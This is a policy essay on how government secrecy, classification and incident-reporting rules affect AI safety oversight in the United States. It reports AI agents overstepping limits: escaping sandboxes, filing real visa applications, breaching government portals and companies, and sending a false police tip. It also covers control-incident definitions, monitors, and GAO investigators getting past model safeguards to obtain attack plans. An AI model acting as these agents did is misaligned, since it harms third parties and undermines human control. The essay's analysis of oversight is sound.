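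A later standard destroyed much of the trust that the DES tables might have earned. In 2006, NIST approved Dual_EC, a method the NSA had written for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the method's built-in constants could also know a second set of numbers that would let them predict its output. They couldn't tell whether anyone had those numbers. In 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC and later withdrew it.

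The danger extended beyond the NSA's targets. In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper revealed that unknown intruders had tampered with its firewall software. They had replaced a constant in its version of Dual_EC with their own, which let them read traffic that customers thought was private.

A review panel advised NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice independently. NIST had published both standards, and it now houses CAISI. The history suggests that secret advice from the NSA can be excellent, but that a civilian agency that can't check it can't tell when the NSA's interests have diverged from the public's.

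### Does secrecy get more costly with time?

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a country that develops technology openly will end up stronger than one that does it in secret. In his view, a secret project loses both the suggestions of outside experts and their help in settling disagreements among its staff, so whoever has more influence tends to win. Managers can also avoid admitting mistakes and tolerate waste that would embarrass them in public, because the people who might expose this are inside the same closed system.

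Kantrowitz thought these problems grow over the years, so secrecy works well in an emergency but badly as a long-term practice. Scientists used to open debate will go on arguing honestly for a while after their work becomes secret, which would explain why the Manhattan Project succeeded. It also suggests why a government might keep secrecy too long, since the benefits come early and are easy to see, while the decline is slow and hidden.

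Kantrowitz's essay is much better at explaining how secrecy could do damage than at showing that it has. It offers few examples and cites few sources. Its weakest claim is that secret organizations get steadily less capable. The NSA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the big defense contractors have worked in secret for decades, and it isn't obvious that they were less capable in the 1980s than in the 1950s. They might have done better in the open, or larger budgets might have hidden a decline, but Kantrowitz would need to show that. If the harm from secrecy stays roughly constant, a government can reasonably accept it as long as the benefits are larger.

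Private companies are another problem for the argument, because they develop most products in secret and many do it well. Kantrowitz could reply that a company eventually has to sell the product, and customers will notice if it doesn't work. A classified test has no such customers. Developers may notice if the NSA's benchmark for AI models is poor, but they have little reason to complain if it is too easy.

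The patent studies support the simpler half of his argument, that researchers do less when they can't see one another's work. They don't test whether secrecy makes institutions decay. The DES tables are evidence against him on that point, because the NSA gave IBM good advice about them after working in secret for two decades.

### What classification costs to run

Secrecy also costs money directly. The government has to investigate people before it clears them, guard buildings, run separate computer networks and review old documents for release. *Secrecy Conceals Some Classification Costs* (Aftergood, 2009) reported an official estimate of $9.85 billion for 2008 across government and industry. The estimate for 2017 was about $18 billion. The oversight office, ISOO, stopped reporting a yearly total after that.

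Even the 2008 figure was incomplete, because six intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, had classified their estimates. Most of them had let ISOO include their costs in its public reports until 2005, and Aftergood saw no security reason for the change.

These sums cover the whole security system, most of which has nothing to do with research, so they don't show what classifying an AI safety test would cost. A developer or university new to classified work would have to pay for secure rooms and wait for clearances before starting, while an agency that already has both would pay much less.

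Some of the money protects information that doesn't need to be classified. At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a Pentagon security official, guessed that about half of classified information was overclassified. William Leonard, then the head of ISOO, thought the share might be higher. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read for it should not have been classified.

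These people had seen many secrets, but they were giving impressions. Nobody has checked a random sample of all classified documents against an agreed standard, and people would disagree about many of them. The interagency panel that hears appeals has released at least part of most of the documents it has ruled on, but people appeal when they think they have a good chance, so its record probably exaggerates the problem. Like the patent reviewers who preferred to play it safe, officials do have an incentive to classify too much, because they may lose their jobs for releasing something harmful but will rarely hear about it if they classify something harmless.

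### How much of this applies to AI safety?

Secrecy could harm AI safety more than it harmed these fields because AI safety moves so quickly. The secrecy orders that de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied lasted at least three years, long enough for developers to replace a model several times. University researchers may rediscover a general method that the government has classified, as Diffie and Hellman did. But if a classified test finds that a particular model deceives its users, outsiders may be unable to discover this once the developer has retired the model.

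AI safety also relies on outsiders to repeat tests. Gross found that secrecy hit small firms and firms without government contracts hardest, and their equivalents in AI would be startups and independent testers. A large developer that works closely with the NSA resembles the wartime contractors, who could get permission to share secrets with their suppliers. Those contractors' inventions attracted about as much follow-up work as before.

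The anthrax research suggests that a field can grow despite strict vetting, but anthrax research also received a huge increase in public money. CAISI's budget is far too small to have the same effect. If the government required clearances for some AI safety work without paying for more of it, researchers who can easily find jobs at AI companies would have little reason to wait for a clearance.

However, companies already keep much frontier AI work secret. If the government classifies something that a company would never have released, outside researchers lose nothing, just as they lost nothing from secrecy orders that ended before the patent office would have published the invention. The 40% drop in follow-up work therefore overstates the harm classification would do inside AI companies.

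Companies' own secrecy has costs too. Since late 2000, the United States has published most patent applications 18 months after filing, even if no patent has been granted. Patenting and research spending rose after the change, according to an article from CEPR, a European network of economists, although 26 Nobel laureates had opposed it because they feared it would discourage inventors. Company secrecy may therefore already be slowing AI research, and government secrecy would slow it further only where it hides work that companies don't already keep secret.

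Classification can limit the spread of knowledge even when the company was not going to publish. Scientists take general knowledge with them when they change jobs, and companies sometimes show results to a university under contract, but classified material can't spread in these ways without official permission.

The loss is greatest when the government stops publishing something it used to release. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint test results for new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which outside researchers could read and criticize. Without secrecy, reports like those would be public, so the patent studies are much more relevant to them.

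## What happens to developers' security work and incident reports?

AI companies keep much of their security work secret, and few people want them to publish the layout of their defenses. The public would therefore lose less from classifying that work than from the halt to CAISSI's reports on American models. However, some plans for protecting AI companies from spies would also restrict their safety researchers. The Pentagon is designing the system through which companies will report accidents to the government, and its design may determine whether anyone else hears about them.

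### What security teams do

Security work at an AI company starts with protecting the weights. Companies limit who can access them and watch for large data transfers. They also vet employees, because someone with access can copy secrets for a rival or take a bribe. They may disconnect the most sensitive machines from all outside networks, which engineers call an air gap.

Developers' security work now includes containing their own models. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Developers train and test agents in a closed-off environment called a sandbox, often with weaker safeguards to see what the model can do. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a sandbox that failed. Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't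 load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. Between May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

Allowing access only to the websites the task required would probably have prevented this. Some of the measures that stop spies also contain a misbehaving model, so stricter security is worth having even if fears of espionage turn out to be exaggerated.

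### The case for locking down the labs

RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon, proposed five security levels for model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker that the company should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
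| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND thought that level 5 was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from national-security agencies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument in *Situational Awareness*. He wants to protect model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind a model. He thinks these secrets could be worth as much to China as ten times the computing power, and an employee can give one away in a short conversation. According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, though only dozens needed the details of any particular breakthrough. A company that tightened security on its own would fall behind its competitors, so he wants the government to require tighter security at all of them.

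He also argues that secrecy about how to build the models gives safety researchers time. If the United States is a year or two ahead of China, its developers can slow down and make a dangerous model safe, but if they are only a month or two ahead, they will feel they have to rush.

In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that without much better security, American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. By July 2026 a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was about as good at hacking as an American one from February. A leak could explain that, but Chinese researchers may also have developed the methods independently or trained their models on the answers of American ones. Locked doors and background checks would do little to stop independent research or this kind of training. A lockdown gains less time for safety research if China relies less on theft.

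The other question is whether the government would protect secrets better than the companies. Aschenbrenner admits that its record isn't perfect, and his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. His better point is that only the government can do some things, such as threaten leakers with prison. But he also thinks companies could stop ordinary industrial espionage on their own, and notes that trading firms protect formulas that a rival could learn in an hour's conversation.

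The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold reaches a similar conclusion in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), although he has written a book on the failures of American open-government laws and, in his own words, "extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy". He argues that publishing safety evaluations does nothing to stop a spy, and compares the leading labs to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs.

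Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated, with minimal disclosure. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be open about safety but keep their weights and new methods secret. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centers, cleared staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He also backs a bill that would have the NSA write a security "playbook" for AI.

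Arnold's plan is more selective than Aschenbrenner's, but it restricts safety research most where that research matters most. One of his proposed criteria for high risk is whether a model keeps its goals when people try to change them. Alignment researchers badly want to study such a model, and under his plan they would need clearances. He doesn't explain how they would share their findings outside the classified system. His system would also need a new law, because the government can't currently classify information it neither owns nor controls.

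### Working in a locked-down lab

Aschenbrenner gives the most detailed description of what the strictest security would involve:

- **Clearances.** The government would vet researchers, monitor them constantly and restrict their freedom to leave.
- **Secure facilities.** All research staff would work in a SCIF, a room built for handling classified information. The data centers would have air gaps and military-style guards, including those that run finished models for customers.
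- **Separated teams.** Researchers would see only what their own task required, and several people would have to approve before anyone ran code.

A safety researcher who wants to find out why a model gives testers deceptive answers may need the weights, the training data and another team's records of odd behavior. In a locked-down lab, she would need permission for each, and the other team might not be allowed to tell her that its records exist. She couldn't ask a colleague at a university whether he had seen the same thing.

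Aschenbrenner thinks a 10% slowdown would be acceptable, but he offers the figure only as an illustration. Safety research could slow down more than that, because a strange result is often a mistake that someone on another team would recognize.

Many foreign researchers would lose their jobs or move to less sensitive work, since they ordinarily can't get clearances. Deemed-export rules can already restrict what a company shows them. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic shut out the company's own foreign employees, but the controls ended within three weeks, so the episode is weak evidence of what years of exclusion would do.

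Companies could protect weights very strictly and still let their researchers publish what they learn about a model's behavior. Guards and air gaps restrict who can copy the weights, but classification would also restrict what people may say about the model, which is much harder to justify as protection against theft.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

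The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which set a 120-day deadline for its recommendations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They are therefore due around February 12, 2027. Michael, an undersecretary of defense, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account.

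Even so, the task force had already told companies that reporting incidents was a national-security duty, not a voluntary step. It did not say how it would check that they reported or what would happen if they didn't, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios's reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor suggests that independent auditors could report to companies' boards, while officials keep the power to check the companies' claims.

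### Will incident reports be secret?

Officials have not announced whether they will classify the reports, withhold them under FOIA or publish them. Clayton said in mid-October that the task force was still developing the process.

The rules for research results would also apply to security work and incident reports. Unless it had agreed not to, a company could publish its own account of an accident even if officials classified their analysis of it. Companies' freedom to publish would therefore depend largely on whether the Pentagon makes them sign a nondisclosure agreement to take part.

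Even an unclassified report might never become public. FOIA's Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company no longer has to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Instead, it generally has to show that it keeps such information private. A description of how an agent escaped its sandbox would often qualify.

Public access to the reports also depends on who holds them. The Pentagon is subject to FOIA, but courts exempt White House groups that only advise the president. In 1993 a federal appeals court applied that exemption to a Reagan-era task force on regulation, which consisted largely of cabinet members. The Super Intelligence Force could claim the same exemption as long as it only gives advice, but that claim would be harder to make if it started giving companies orders.

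Congress could settle some of this. On September 29, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have or want at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

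These suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access and protect weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report material security incidents, such as espionage, theft or sabotage. If something posed an acute national-security risk, the company would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to tell the House and Senate Armed Services committees.

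The bill would give the government much more information about companies' security, and would also inform some members of Congress. But it applies to companies only through their Pentagon business. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May 2026 agreements with eight companies because of a dispute over the military use of Anthropic's models. A developer that stopped all sales to the Pentagon wouldn't have to report anything under the bill, even though its models might be just as attractive to spies.

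Sending reports to a civilian department wouldn't necessarily make them public either. A House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of highly capable models to report dangerous behavior and security failures to the Commerce Department within seven days, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* notes that the bill would protect these reports from public disclosure. Commerce could share them with intelligence agencies, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarizes a voluntary alternative, under which NIST would support a national database of AI flaws.

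### The October 16 practices

The day after the task force adopted its charter, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA publicly released their ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, the agencies tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They recommend giving agents as little access as possible, planting tripwires called "canaries" to catch any agents that escape, and checking that the monitors work before restarting.

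The agencies also define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so compromise the policies, controls or security measures that define their task or keep humans in charge. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which someone attacks a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system itself. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

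This definition is voluntary, but it covers much more than state laws do. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta (2026) find in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the known breakouts has clearly met the states' definition. The visa applications would probably count as a control incident under the voluntary definition, even though they did no obvious damage.

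The definition of a control incident also leaves out cases where an outsider hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, because the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder objects that the practices also address only those who train, test or deploy agents, not the organizations that agents break into. He has security services to sell, but both points are correct. Michael's reporting system may fill part of the gap in the definition because it's supposed to cover hacks and jailbreaks too.

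After an incident, the agencies want developers to tell the people affected, make any report the law requires, and voluntarily share details with CAISSI and the NSA. They also want developers to inform the public "where appropriate, as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Both the company and the agencies can decide that publication isn't appropriate. CAISSI has largely stopped publishing its findings on American models, and the NSA works in secret by default, so the public is unlikely to hear much from either.

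### Companies were already slow to tell

Companies have often been slow to disclose incidents even without government involvement, so defense agencies are not to blame for all this secrecy. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering it, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come before OpenAI knew about the breach, but OpenAI chose to wait the last month. The company later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting until its investigation was complete.

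Other companies have similar records. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during an outside lab's test. Google confirmed the breach about four months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. On July 18, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took 72 days to notice and told the police in early October. A faster reporting rule wouldn't have helped much there, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

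The advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organizations told the Senate that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". That is a fair description of these cases, but not of every incident. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, OpenAI published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate. Anthropic has also published a report on its own models' breakouts.

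Security agencies' records also vary. In May 2026, CISA learned from a reporter that keys to some of its internal cloud systems were in a public code repository. The researcher who found them had already sent nine emails without getting an answer. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how the agency then published an account of its mistakes. Six days later, CISA and four allied agencies advised software companies to avoid blanket nondisclosure agreements and silent fixes. CISA isn't an intelligence agency, but its example shows that an agency can work on national security and still admit failure in public.

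A Pentagon reporting system would probably make the government better informed than it is under companies' current practices. Early warnings might also reach victims sooner, if officials pass them on. But the public could be worse off if companies report privately to the Pentagon instead of publishing reports like the one OpenAI published on Hugging Face. There's no evidence yet that companies will do this, but reporting privately would be easier, and a nondisclosure agreement could prevent them from publishing at all.

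### Candor or learning?

The best reason to keep incident reports confidential is that people may be more honest in them. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that the same information could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to run incident investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate, which can help keep the results out of court. If companies expect every report to become evidence, they will probably write less down.

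But secrecy from the public doesn't protect a company from the government. The Super Intelligence Force wants "candid and comprehensive" conversations with companies, yet its leaders have said that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". One of them, Ferguson, runs the FTC, which can take companies to court. A company might reasonably worry more about telling him than about telling a newspaper. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a full account either. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

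Aviation has a better arrangement. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and close calls confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and puts the reports in a public database. The aviation regulator generally can't use a report against the pilot unless it involves an accident or a crime. This gives pilots a reason to be honest and lets everyone else learn from their reports.

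Aviation's anonymized incident reporting would be harder to copy for AI, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and readers could often guess which company a report came from. It might still work for near-misses if the reports described the type of failure and left out the model and the task.

Public reports let people outside the government and the reporting company act on what happened. Another developer, for example, can check whether its own sandbox has the same flaw. Slides from NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body, from information sharing, in which developers, researchers and governments learn from one another. A closed system provides incident reporting but doesn't necessarily lead to information sharing. For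 this reason, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government at a Senate hearing in September to publish more about incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

Confidentiality is therefore most useful for near-misses. They harm nobody outside the company, so outsiders are unlikely to learn of them unless the company discloses them. The case for keeping the whole event secret is much weaker once an agent has broken into someone else's system, because the victim may discover it anyway and other possible victims need a warning.

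## Who outside the executive branch can still check the work?

If companies report accidents privately to the Pentagon, the public has to rely on others to find out whether officials did anything useful with the reports. The same is true of the NSA's secret benchmark. Congress, judges, journalists, scientists and unhappy employees have all exposed government mistakes before. Classification hampers each of them in a different way, and AI adds another difficulty.

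### A black box inside a black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national-security lawyer, calls this problem the "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy around national-security work. The inner box is the AI system, whose decision-making can be opaque even to its creators, according to Lawfare's introduction to a conversation with her.

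A senator who asks about an ordinary secret program can usually find an official who knows why the agency acted as it did, but with an AI system there may be no such person. According to the Social Science Research Council's description of Deeks's book, AI makes security decisions harder to understand even for the officials who make them. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks lists those who normally keep classified policy in check: Congress, the courts, the executive branch's own lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She expects AI to make their job harder and sees no single remedy.

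Deeks writes about agencies that use AI to make their own decisions. An agency's tests of a commercial model are easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can buy access to many of these models and probe them without the agency's help. But outsiders can't do this with a model that its developer hasn't released, and they can't tell how a public model would do on the NSA's tasks.

### Evaluators, academics and reporters

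Third-party evaluators need a company's permission to check its work even when nothing is classified. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that outside auditors and policymakers cannot see the dangers of models a company has not yet released. But a company can quickly give evaluators access by signing a contract, as OpenAI did when it let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack.

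For classified work, the evaluator's staff need clearances. The organization usually needs one too, and a government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The evaluator would then be independent of the developer but not of the government, which could end its access and would decide what it could publish. METR's report on Hugging Face was useful largely because everyone could read it.

Academics can check even less, because they can't repeat a classified test without its questions and scoring rules. If a university writes its own test and gets a different result, the mistake could be in either test, and outsiders can't compare the two to find it.

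Reporters can sometimes notice when the government removes public information. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a web page about its agreements to test models from Google, xAI and Microsoft, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Reuters could notice this only because the department had announced the agreements a week earlier. Journalists need sources to report on information that was never public. Nolan relied on them to cover the White House's framework for testing models in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

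Classification makes inside sources much harder to find, because they risk going to prison instead of losing their jobs. It also makes their claims hard to check. The Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* relies on one anonymous official, who said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had found the flaws together in a testing exercise. This is important if true, but the public can't find out how serious the flaws were or whether anyone has fixed them, and an official who wanted to advertise the model or frighten Congress could have told the same story.

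### Congress behind closed doors

Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance because of their office, but their staff need clearances. Giving work to the NSA also changes which members oversee that work. The science and commerce committees oversee NIST, and anyone could read the reports CAISI published. The NSA answers mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees, which do much of their oversight in private. Representatives who aren't on the House Intelligence Committee have to ask it for access to its files, and it sometimes refuses.

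The cleared committees can investigate in depth. For its study of the CIA's interrogation program, the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed more than six million pages of agency records and wrote a report of some 6,700 pages, which no newspaper could have done. But oversight of AI models can't wait as long as that study took. The committee began in 2009 and didn't publish even a summary until December 2014, and the full report is still classified.

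Members of Congress who learn of a problem in secret also have trouble doing anything about it. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock people, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. He could not win the argument while voters and most experts were unable to join it. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leak revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the program in 2015.

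Committees can cut an agency's budget without explaining why in public, which gives them power over a stubborn official. They are less able to judge a technical test. If the NSA told the Intelligence Committee that its benchmark was sound, the committee would need staff who understand both AI testing and hacking to check this.

### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a legislative branch agency, investigates for Congress. In the spring of 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users and, without telling the developers, tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. They tested two of the models, chosen at random, on a bombing meant to kill many people and the other two on an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

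All four models at first refused, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, and each model gave them usable attack information in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the information wasn't new, but the models put it together much faster than a person would have. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who confirmed that the explosives would detonate.

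GAO released the report on November 18. It withheld the prompts, the recipes and the methods of bypassing the safeguards, and it labeled the models Platforms A to D so readers couldn't tell which model produced which plan. But it still disclosed enough for people to criticize the test. Anthropic objected that GAO had given the models different tasks and had not measured how far a person could get without AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO conceded that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the models.

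The companies also had information they could act on. OpenAI reviewed the requests with its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said the model refused the prompts behind three answers that had fallen short of OpenAI's policies. Outsiders can't check this claim because they don't have the prompts.

The withheld details matter in one respect, because without them a reader can't tell how much of the work the AI did. GAO's investigators filled out the plans with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify this, and GAO referred OpenAI to the methods section. An independent expert who could see the transcripts might settle the question quickly.

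GAO told the public that the safeguards had failed and roughly how it knew, without publishing bomb-making instructions. That is a good precedent for the NSA. But GAO's investigators could test a commercial product through paid accounts without permission from the agency or company they were checking, an advantage they would lose in classified work.

GAO would need such permission to examine the NSA's benchmark. It has staff with security clearances and regularly audits secret weapons programs, but it has had more trouble with intelligence agencies. Under a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence, those agencies must cooperate with GAO but generally may not give it information for reviews of core intelligence activities. The directive leaves those reviews to the intelligence committees. Testing a commercial AI model hardly seems like a core intelligence activity, but the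 NSA might argue that its testing methods count as one.

A second request may show how much GAO can find out. In March 2026, Representative Pfluger (2026) asked it to examine, among other things, how terrorists' use of AI had changed the work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Investigators can't learn that by using a chatbot. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the covert tests, is due to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee and has promised an early hearing on AI.

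### Courts and the state secrets privilege

Courts can order agencies to release records, and Protect Democracy has asked a court to order the release of the framework. But judges usually defer to officials about what would damage national security. In other lawsuits, the government can claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger the country. If the case can't go on without that evidence, the judge dismisses it.

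The Supreme Court's leading decision on the state secrets privilege concerned a safety report. In 1948, a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court ruled for the Air Force without reading the report.

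The report was public by 2000, when the daughter of one of the engineers found it. It contained no technical details of the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force hadn't installed heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires. The families went back to court, but judges refused to reopen the case, partly because the report might still have revealed something about the bomber to an enemy in 1953. That is possible, but the families' lawyers needed the same information to prove negligence.

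The same could happen after an AI accident. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network and the hospital sues the developer, arguing that a classified test had revealed the danger months earlier. The government can claim the state secrets privilege even though it isn't a party to the case. It did so in a lawsuit against a Boeing subsidiary over flights for the CIA's secret detention program, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The hospital could still win if it had other evidence, such as the developer's own unclassified tests.

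People also need to know that something happened before they can sue over it. A startup that lost a customer because the NSA had kept it off a list of trusted partners might never find out why.

### What auditors may look at

Two new arrangements rely on outside auditors. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page agreement that President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 (summarized in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of this work.

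The auditor, who reports to the board committee, is supposed to find out whether the company's controls work. But the accord doesn't set a common testing method or establish a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A board that wants to know about problems will learn a lot from the audit, but the public may not.

Illinois has the only American law that requires independent audits of frontier AI developers. From January 1, 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor must have access to all the materials it needs, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar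 on Frontier AI*.

The developer decides what to redact and may remove whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States. It can therefore withhold information on national-security grounds even if no official has classified it. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the secrecy permits. The state gets the redacted copy as well, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full one, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. The developer must keep the original for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so a court might be able to obtain it later.

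Neither arrangement gives an auditor a right to classified material. A state can't grant clearances, and a developer that showed an uncleared auditor the NSA's findings would break federal law. So the auditor could read the developer's own test results, including those it had shared with the government, but not what the NSA wrote about them. The version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page also lets the developer make the auditor read sensitive files on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

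If a company releases a model partly because the NSA said it was below the threshold, the auditor can't judge whether that was a good reason. An honest auditor would say so in the report, so readers would at least know that part of the safety case rests on something nobody outside the government has checked.

Accountants have dealt with this problem for decades, because defense contractors sell shares to the public while working on secret programs. Accounting firms use staff with security clearances for some of these audits. But securities law lets an agency head, acting on the president's authority, excuse a company in writing from ordinary bookkeeping duties for national security matters. Investors then have to trust that someone in the government is keeping track of the money.

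### Two kinds of whistleblower

Illinois protects AI company employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state's emergency management agency, its attorney general, a federal authority or their own superiors, and a contract can't forbid it. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person monthly updates on their response. California has similar protections, but New York's law has none for whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

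An intelligence officer who finds the same danger in a classified test has fewer ways to report it. Under a 1998 law, she can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. She can also go to the committees herself, but she must first tell the inspector general and then follow the agency's instructions for contacting the committees securely.

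| | AI company employee in Illinois | Intelligence officer with a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who may hear the details | State officials, a federal authority, superiors | Inspectors general, the intelligence committees |
| Who can slow it down | Nobody, if the employee goes straight to the state | The inspector general and the agency head |
| Protection from retaliation | State law, enforced mainly through courts | Mostly review inside the executive branch |
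| Likely risk of telling a reporter | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Prosecution |

The official who is supposed to send an intelligence officer's complaint to Congress can hold it up. In 2019, an officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence, on the advice of Justice Department lawyers, didn't send it to Congress by the seven-day deadline. He handed it over only after the inspector general had told the committees that it existed and newspapers had reported the story.

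That history matters because the current director, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. If an officer complained about the task force to the intelligence community's inspector general, the complaint would normally go to Clayton before it reached Congress. The inspector general's job is also less secure than it used to be, because Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

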